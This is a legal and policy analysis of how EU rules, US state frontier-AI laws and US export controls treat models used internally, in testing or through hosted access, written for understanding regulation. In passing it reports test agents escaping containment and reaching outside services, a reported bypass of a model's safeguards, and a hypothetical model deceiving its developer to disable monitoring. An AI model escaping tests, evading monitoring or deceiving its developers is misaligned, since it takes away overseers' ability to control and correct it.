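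On 14 October Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the office had begun enforcing the rules, but did not name any company. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests about the incidents.

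Lawyers immediately questioned whether the Act could apply to an agent that escaped from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thought it a stretch to say that a developer had put such an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose customers include Europeans. The Commission compares such an incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

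Scannell's argument is stronger on this point. The definitions of both triggers require someone to supply a model or system, and a lab does not supply a model by losing control of it. A model can also affect the EU market without being placed on it, just as a fire in a toy factory can damage the shop next door without placing the factory's toys on the market.

The Commission might have more success with Article 2(8), which does not exempt testing in real-world conditions from the Act. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on its performance. That definition describes a planned trial, so it does not easily cover a test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment.

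A third approach relies on the provider's duty to assess systemic risks, which avoids the question of whether an escape counts as supply. If a model is on the market, or later reaches it, that duty extends back through its development. An incident during a test could then be evidence that the provider had assessed those risks badly. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that people familiar with the matter expect a similar argument. This approach seems the strongest of the three because it depends on what the provider failed to do rather than on where the model went. It would still fail for a model that the provider never placed on the market. Article 2(8) exempts only testing before market entry, so it would not exempt a test of a model already on sale.

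The Commission was already applying the Act to tests in an earlier incident. In May, OpenAI models under test had interacted with RubyGems, a public service that distributes software packages. OpenAI did not report it, and Soares writes that the Commission admitted the Act required a report. OpenAI did notify the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the Act, according to Euractiv. The notification does not prove that the Act applied, since a company may report out of caution, but it makes it a little harder to claim later that testing is wholly exempt.

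The remedies pose another problem, because withdrawing or recalling a product makes sense only if customers have it. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation and saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggested that the office look at measures to prevent such incidents, possibly including limits on models' internet access, and check whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their commitments under the code of practice. Both companies have signed the code, which commits them to reassessing risks after a serious incident.

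Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office had sufficient powers but lacked political backing, resources and technical expertise. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Euronews (2026) that the Commission should not focus its enforcement entirely on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights.

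By early December, according to the Bloomberg report, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies. Neither company has received a finding against it, and no court has ruled on whether the Act covers testing.

### Claude Mythos and selected partners

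A developer can also supply a model to a few chosen customers. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5 with strong cybersecurity abilities. EU authorities had no access for the first months, but Agence Europe reported that by June Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A US order that month against foreign access to Anthropic's newer models then showed how easily access from abroad could end.

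Even a small launch can trigger the Act, because the definition of "making available" sets no minimum number of customers and does not require payment. Anthropic would place the model on the EU market by letting a single bank in Frankfurt use it for ordinary work. Calling the release a preview would probably not change that, since the bank would be using the model in its business rather than helping to test a prototype.

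The answer is less clear if all the partners are outside the EU. Suppose a US software company uses the model to find and fix flaws in a program that millions of Europeans run. Those Europeans benefit from the model's work but never use it, and the program does not contain it. One could argue that this use fits the Commission's list, which includes using a model in an internal process essential to a product for others. But security checks are only one part of making software, and the company could presumably have found some of the flaws by other means. Accepting the argument would also extend the Act to almost any professional use of a model by a firm with European customers.

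Even if a partner in the EU had access, the Act would not have given the authorities a copy of the model or an account to test it with. A provider that places a model on the market must assess risks, keep documentation and report incidents. Regulators must request access, and until August 2026 the AI Office could not compel a provider to grant it. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the full powers took effect. The delay over Mythos therefore had more to do with the Act's timetable than with whether the model had been placed on the market.

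The timetable no longer protects a provider that refuses. But if the provider supplies a powerful model only to partners outside the EU, the AI Office may first have to establish that the model is on the EU market, and the provider and its partners would hold much of the evidence.

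## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: duties tied to training, deployment and internal use

Lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to a model that stays in-house. Laws in California, New York and Illinois expressly mention internal use and attach some duties to it, but they require a developer to publish a report on each model only when it makes that model available to someone else.

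California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, borrows heavily from both laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

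### Who the laws cover, and what counts as deployment

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model over the threshold, perhaps while staff are already using an earlier version.

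A firm becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, if it intends to use that much computing power. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers.

"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Publishing weights and selling API access, even to one outside customer, both count, so a developer cannot avoid the duty by switching from downloads to hosting, as firms could with the GPL.

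The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of deployment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also leaves out access given mainly for research.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
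| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for large developers | More than $500 million a year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| "Deploy" | Make available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation | Same | Same, but research access is also excepted |
| From training onwards | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework | Same, and they file a statement with the state before developing a model there | Same as New York |
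| At deployment | All frontier developers publish a report; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Internal use | Framework covers it; large developers send the state risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
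| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

Lawyers differ on when transparency reporting starts in Illinois. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028, but the enacted text applies that date only to the framework and the audit. As worded, the law requires reports at deployment from 2027. The difference may matter little, since a large developer will already be publishing such reports for California.

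### One model under SB 53

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue last year trains a model from January to March, using well over the threshold amount of compute. Its staff start using the model in April, and the company offers it through an API in October.

During training, the company must have a published "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and how it secures unreleased model weights. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The company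 does not have to tell the state that training has begun. SB 53 prescribes no particular tests and mainly requires the company to follow its own framework.

Staff use of the model in April does not count as deployment, so no public report is due. The company's framework must already describe how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to "use it extensively internally" and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. Every three months, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so it would normally send two before the API opens. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

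If an outside laboratory tests the model in August, the company still hasn't deployed it, but giving a bank early access for ordinary work counts as deployment. A pilot in which the bank does real work and also reports faults may or may not count, depending on the primary purpose of the access. The company would hold most of the evidence about that purpose.

The company must publish a transparency report by the time the API opens in October. The report gives the release date, intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts. As a large developer, the company must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The public therefore gets this information about six months after staff began relying on the model.

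Once a model counts as a frontier model, the duty to report incidents applies at every stage. The company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Suppose that in June the model deceives the company in order to disable its monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company must report the incident even though no customer has used the model.

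Other incidents, such as theft of the weights or loss of control, must be reported only if they lead to death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The summer 2026 intrusions by OpenAI and Anthropic models would probably not qualify if nobody was hurt, unless the models had also deceived their developers in the way described. The reporting duty applies however the company delivers the model, but it misses some of the events a regulator would most want to know about.

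### A lab that sells nothing

The revenue test makes the laws depend partly on sales. A lab funded by investors could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and use it only for its own research. If neither the lab nor its affiliates had revenue, it would not be a large frontier developer, and California would not require it to provide a framework or summaries of internal-use risk. It would still have to report critical incidents, but SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers.

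New York's original Act would have covered this lab. The Act counted a company as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test and dropped a lower cost threshold for distilled models. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

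Lawmakers used the revenue test to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, a concern stated in SB 53's findings. But a lab that can pay for 10^26 operations is hardly small in the relevant sense, and spending seems a better measure than revenue of whether a firm can afford to comply.

### The gaps that Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper compared four frameworks as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its code of practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation bill. They examined whether each framework covers internal deployment, how it deals with systems that keep changing, and what regulators can find out. They studied legal texts, so their comparison doesn't show how companies or officials behave. They found three gaps, which appear in the enacted state laws to different degrees.

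The first is unclear scope. Kwon and Casper object that neither state defines "extensive" internal use, and they treat the phrase as the threshold at which duties begin. But the word "extensively" appears only once in SB 53, in the list of what the framework must describe, so it would be a threshold only for part of the framework. The quarterly summaries cover internal use of any extent, so a company cannot avoid them by arguing that its use is modest. The summary requirement has a different weakness, because a company must summarise "any assessment" of internal-use risk and its own framework largely determines when it makes one.

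Geographic scope may be a bigger problem in New York. The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model on sale nationwide easily meets that condition, but one that only engineers in San Francisco use may not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because developers will operate in those states anyway. That argument is convincing for models on sale but less so for models used only in-house, where most of the coverage probably comes from California's law.

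Kwon and Casper's second gap is that compliance checks happen at fixed points, while systems change continuously. They imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily through February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, yet no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. This criticism holds for public reports, because a new report is due for a "substantially modified" model, and the company explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. DLA Piper (2025) similarly points out that SB 53 does not define a "material modification" of the framework itself.

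The criticism is weaker for internal use, because summaries are due every three months rather than once. California lets a company choose a slower schedule if it is reasonable. New York and Illinois require the state to agree to the slower schedule, which gives officials some leverage over a company whose systems change quickly. New York's office can also write rules and consider requiring further reports, so it could specify, without waiting for the legislature, which changes a company must disclose.

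The third gap is regulators' lack of information. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 has no register of covered developers, while New York requires large developers to file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement names the company, its owners and its contacts but does not list its models, so officials might not know which ones to ask about. Whistleblowers may provide some of this information in California, where the law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, but New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent section.

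Both laws also require summaries rather than test results or logs, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify the summaries. This part of their paper is now out of date because Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the framework, the deployment reports and the summaries of internal-use risk. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings.

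An audit of this kind should catch a company that ignores its own framework. It is less likely to catch a weak framework, because the auditor reports on compliance and internal controls, not on whether the model is safe. No auditor has done one yet. The first public figures on incidents are due in an anonymised report that California's Office of Emergency Services must publish from 1 January 2027. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer.

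### Should internal use carry lighter duties?

One reasonable argument for keeping the heaviest duties at deployment is that researchers try many versions of a model, most of which nobody will use for anything important. If a firm had to file a report each time an employee tried one, it would run fewer experiments, including safety experiments. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could discourage useful research. They also take trade secrets seriously, since competitors may learn what a company has discovered from a description of an unreleased model, and a government database can leak.

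The other argument is that a company knows its staff and controls their work, while anyone with a credit card may be able to use a public API. On this view, a model kept in-house has little contact with the outside world, so it poses less risk to outsiders.

The main reply is that it would be odd to call a system an experiment when it writes most of a company's code. This reply relies on what companies have said about their own work. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code, and another that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI's Sam Altman set a goal of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Executives have commercial reasons to make these claims, and a share of code is a poor measure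 of risk. But the claims are consistent with Axios' 2026 report that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model.

In-house use of a model can also affect people who have no access to it. Elon Musk wrote in 2025 that Grok, the model from his company xAI, would read more than 100 million posts a day to choose what users of his social network see. xAI also sells Grok, so the model needs a deployment report anyway. But a company that used a model only to choose posts could argue that it had made recommendations available to the public, not the model. The summer 2026 intrusions counter the claim about exposure more directly, because those models reached outside systems while still being tested.

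Under the states' compromise, the public gets a report at deployment and officials get confidential summaries before that. That division seems sensible. Confidentiality answers much of the trade-secret objection, and Kwon and Casper point to similar arrangements in banking, nuclear power and medicine. The objection about research freedom applies most strongly to a rule requiring permission before each use, and none of the three laws has one. A few pages every three months is a light burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. A weakness is that officials in California and New York must take the summaries largely on trust.

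### Federal attempts to override the state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of other attempts to override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state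 laws.

The pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a lighter one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

Congress can displace state laws, and two proposals would affect the frontier laws differently. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would displace state laws for three years unless Congress renewed it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft could displace all three frontier laws, although it would not apply after deployment. If so, the states might keep some power over deployed models but lose the duties that apply during training and internal use, which are the ones that don't depend on how a model is delivered.

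The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Supporters want a single national standard. In exchange, the bill would put internal use under federal rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says that a developer's framework must cover internal-use decisions, and that the Commerce Department has 180 days to set criteria for substantial changes to a model. According to PolicyRisk, the commerce secretary could also suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The three state laws give no state official that power. Because the bill's coverage depends partly on spending, it might also cover a lab that sells nothing.

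The prospects of the federal bill, HB9925, are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of the House in January. On 19 November Trahan, a Democrat, called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective. The comparison could be difficult if, for instance, Illinois required a private audit and federal law required a licensed evaluator to examine the same company.

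The state laws already allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements. California and New York can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule at least as strict as their own. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its Act more broadly, but only if the federal rule also required independent audits.

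## US export controls: renting chips and using hosted models

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but the Commerce Department already has wide power over technology that leaves the United States. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly cover civilian products with possible military uses. The regulations usually apply when something is exported. A firm that ships a machine tool to a buyer in Turkey has clearly exported something, but it is harder to say what a firm has exported when a customer in Shenzhen trains a model on chips in Malaysia or sends a question to a model running in Oregon.

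### What counts as an export

The regulations apply to goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use another item, such as the design files for a chip. A firm exports these when it sends them out of the country, including by emailing a file or offering software for download abroad. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

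Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, even though nothing crosses a border. This is called a deemed export, and its destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose a chip design firm in Texas hires an Iranian engineer on a work visa. If the firm lets her read controlled design files at work, it is exporting them to Iran. Once she becomes a permanent resident of the United States, she is no longer a foreign person, and the firm can show her the files freely.

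A release has to reveal the technology or source code to someone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

US law also applies to an item after it has left the country. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and changing its user or its use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either may need a US licence, even if no American is involved.

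Renting out computing power long fell outside all of these categories. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took the same view of hosted software: a company could run a program on a US server and let foreigners use it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The customer was buying a service, and the underlying hardware and software did not move. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on them widely, and they were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

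The reasoning resembles that of the GPL, under which a firm that does not distribute copies of a program does not have to release its source code. BIS could not have had AI chips in mind either, because it did not start restricting their sale to China until October 2022.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

The chip controls had an obvious weakness at first, since a Chinese company could have its subsidiary in another country buy the chips. BIS dealt with this in November 2023 by requiring a licence for sales to any company whose headquarters are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer itself is located. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that this requirement still applied. ("D:5" is the regulations' label for the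 embargoed countries.)

Chinese labs could still rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. Suppose a Chinese lab wants 10,000 restricted chips for six months. Neither the lab nor its Malaysian subsidiary may buy them without a licence, but a Malaysian-owned data-centre company can lawfully buy the chips and rent them to the lab. The lab sends its code and data over the internet, trains its model and downloads the finished weights. It ends up with the same model as if it had owned the chips, and under the 2009 advice none of this counts as an export to China.

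There are arguments for letting Chinese companies rent chips. A cloud provider can cut off a customer, while a chip in Shanghai is out of reach, and rent paid to an operator in a friendly country doesn't build up China's own data centres. But cutting off a customer doesn't recover the model weights it has already downloaded, and preventing Chinese companies from training advanced models was a large part of the reason for controlling the chips.

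Many in Congress thought BIS needed new powers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items the same way it regulates exports of those items. The bill was still pending in June, when another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, appeared. Meanwhile, BIS had made a smaller fix in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made checks on remote access a condition of licences for certain chips going to China but did not address chips in third countries.

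### The remote access rule of November 2026

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule, which came into force three days later, before the agency had considered public comments. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by using data centres in third countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (US agencies now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" under an executive order.) The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the same announcement. This arrangement is unusual, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked on it to The Next Web.

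The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the export of chips according to who will later rent them, but does not declare that renting out a chip is itself an export. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule is not a ban, because officials decide on applications case by case.

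Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a leading lab would use to train a new model.

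Suppose a Norwegian company imports 2,000 H100s to serve customers in Oslo. It has no Chinese customers, so the new requirement does not apply. The following spring it agrees to rent 1,000 of the chips to a lab in Beijing. Those chips total 15.8 million units, which is above the threshold, and the change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so the company must get a licence first. It needs the licence even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. If it rented out only 500 chips, it would stay below the threshold.

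A customer might try to stay below the threshold by renting a few hundred chips from each of several data centres. The rule adds together "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads over a network as a single whole. This seems better suited to training than to running a finished model, because a lab training one large model across several sites has to connect them closely, while copies of a finished model can answer questions at ten unconnected sites.

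The largest exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. BIS does not consider these a comparable threat to national security. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and it is hard to tell from outside the building which they are doing. An operator renting chips to a big Chinese social network would have to monitor how they were used or trust what the company said.

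The new requirement also has a geographic gap, because it still applies only when chips are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips in a Virginia data centre have not been exported, so a Chinese company that rents them seems to fall outside the requirement, and the rule's summary refers to overseas data centres. American officials can presumably put pressure on an operator in Virginia more easily than on one in Johor, which may be why they worried less about rentals in the United States.

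The legal problem is harder for data centres that already had large Chinese tenants. They have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue the service. The chips are already in place and their use is not changing, so it isn't obvious what transaction the licence would authorise. An operator that ignores the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which would hurt a company that needs more chips but hardly affect one that has enough. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments as contestable.

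The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Like the older controls, this part of the rule applies when chips are physically shipped, so officials can ask questions before the chips reach countries where they expect diversion. This helps because the rest of the rule depends on suppliers finding out who really owns their customers' customers.

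The rule probably does not apply to ordinary API customers. It controls chips, servers and related software and technology, and a Chinese company that pays for answers from a hosted model is buying the model's output rather than time on a chip. One could argue that the rule does apply to a very large customer, because the licence requirement covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, and BIS's stated concerns include running advanced models as well as training them. An overseas data centre that ran a model continuously for one Chinese company would be using many chips on that company's behalf. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could settle the question in the final version.

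### The 2025 control on model weights

For a few months the US government had a rule written specifically for AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the control excluded models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and all open-weight models. It also covered some weights produced abroad, if the developer had trained the model on chips made with US technology.

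The rule controlled the weights, so it did not restrict ordinary use through an API. A US lab would generally have needed a licence to send the weights of its best model to a firm in Mumbai, but not to keep them in Oregon and answer the firm's questions over the internet. This distinction seems sensible, because a lab can end a customer's access to a hosted model but can't take back weights it has sent. It is stranger that a lab needed permission to give weights to one Indian company but not to publish them for the whole world. That exclusion fits the general principle that export law does not control published information, but it isn't based on how dangerous the model is.

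Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before compliance was due to begin, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. The formal rescission came eighteen months later, in the November 2026 rule, which deleted the entry for model weights. When Commerce decided to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the entry was therefore still in the regulations, but the government had already said it would rescind the rule, and Commerce relied on other provisions.

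### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, requiring a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees lost the right to use the models.

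The export order took effect at once, and Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone within hours, including Americans in the United States.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' differing accounts of the reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon. The government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow weakness, which exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Neither side published enough evidence for an outsider to judge which account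 was right.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. For the next few days, selected defenders of American infrastructure could use Mythos 5, which had some of its safeguards removed, while the public could not use the more heavily guarded Fable 5. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were, since it knew the partners by name.

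Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to DW, the withdrawal followed undertakings by Anthropic, including one to look actively for security problems and address them. Commerce did not give up its claim that it could impose such controls. In the text quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the decision on "the diversion risks now presented" by the models and stated that their export, "including deemed export", no longer required a licence.

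### Is a reply an export?

In the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited § 744.22 of the regulations, under which BIS can tell a company that an export needs a licence because of the risk that it will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

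The second ground does not fit the order well. Section 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter barred every foreign national without a licence, including civilians from countries such as Denmark. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. One possible defence is that Anthropic could not distinguish foreign intelligence officers from other foreign users.

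The larger dispute is over what counts as an "export". Giving someone the weights is the clearest case, because the weights are the technology itself, and an employee who works with them directly has probably received a release. If Commerce had restricted only the weights, the order would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign researchers but none of its customers. Rozenshtein points out that those researchers might have been best able to fix the problem.

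A customer who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets back text, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the model. BIS's cloud advice and its 2016 statement about potential access support this view.

Commerce's best counterargument is probably that a firm can use distillation, training its own model on another model's answers. If enough answers can transfer much of what a model can do, using the model is harder to distinguish from receiving it. Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs extracted abilities from its models this way, so it would be awkward for the company to deny the risk.

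Against this, the Harvard Law Review essay compares a hosted model with object code, the executable form of a program. A patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code. The regulations still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, so a firm in Texas may give its Iranian engineer a finished program even when it could not show her the source code. By the same reasoning, a chat with a hosted model should not count as a release just because chats can be used to distill the model.

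The comparison is persuasive for users inside the United States, and arguably too generous to Commerce, because a person with object code has the whole program, unlike a user of a hosted model. It is less useful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export regardless of what the recipient can learn from it. Whether Anthropic has sent the model anywhere when a customer in Toronto uses it depends instead on BIS's cloud advice. That advice is only an interpretation, which BIS could change, though it would probably announce the change to everyone who relied on it.

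Rozenshtein suggests that the model's replies might be the technology, which would avoid the problem of release altogether. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. If Fable wrote out a working method for using a controlled hacking tool, that text might itself be controlled, and the provider plainly releases it to whoever asked. An advantage of this theory is that a rule about outputs can treat a reply that helps to break into a power station differently from a less dangerous one that corrects a spreadsheet.

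It does not justify this particular order. Commerce placed the licence requirement on the two named models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone build or use. Most answers give no such help. To bar all of them, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also wrote before Bloomberg published the letter and had to guess at its legal basis. He thought the framework plausible on its face but found it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. Mayer Brown notes that the regulations add a further obstacle, because they refer to information "required" for an item where the statute uses "necessary", and export lawyers read "required" narrowly.

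Anthropic might have had another defence, since the regulations do not apply to software that a company has made widely available. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this defence plausible. But it is difficult to reconcile with the main argument, because if customers never receive the model, it is hard to say that Anthropic has published it to them.

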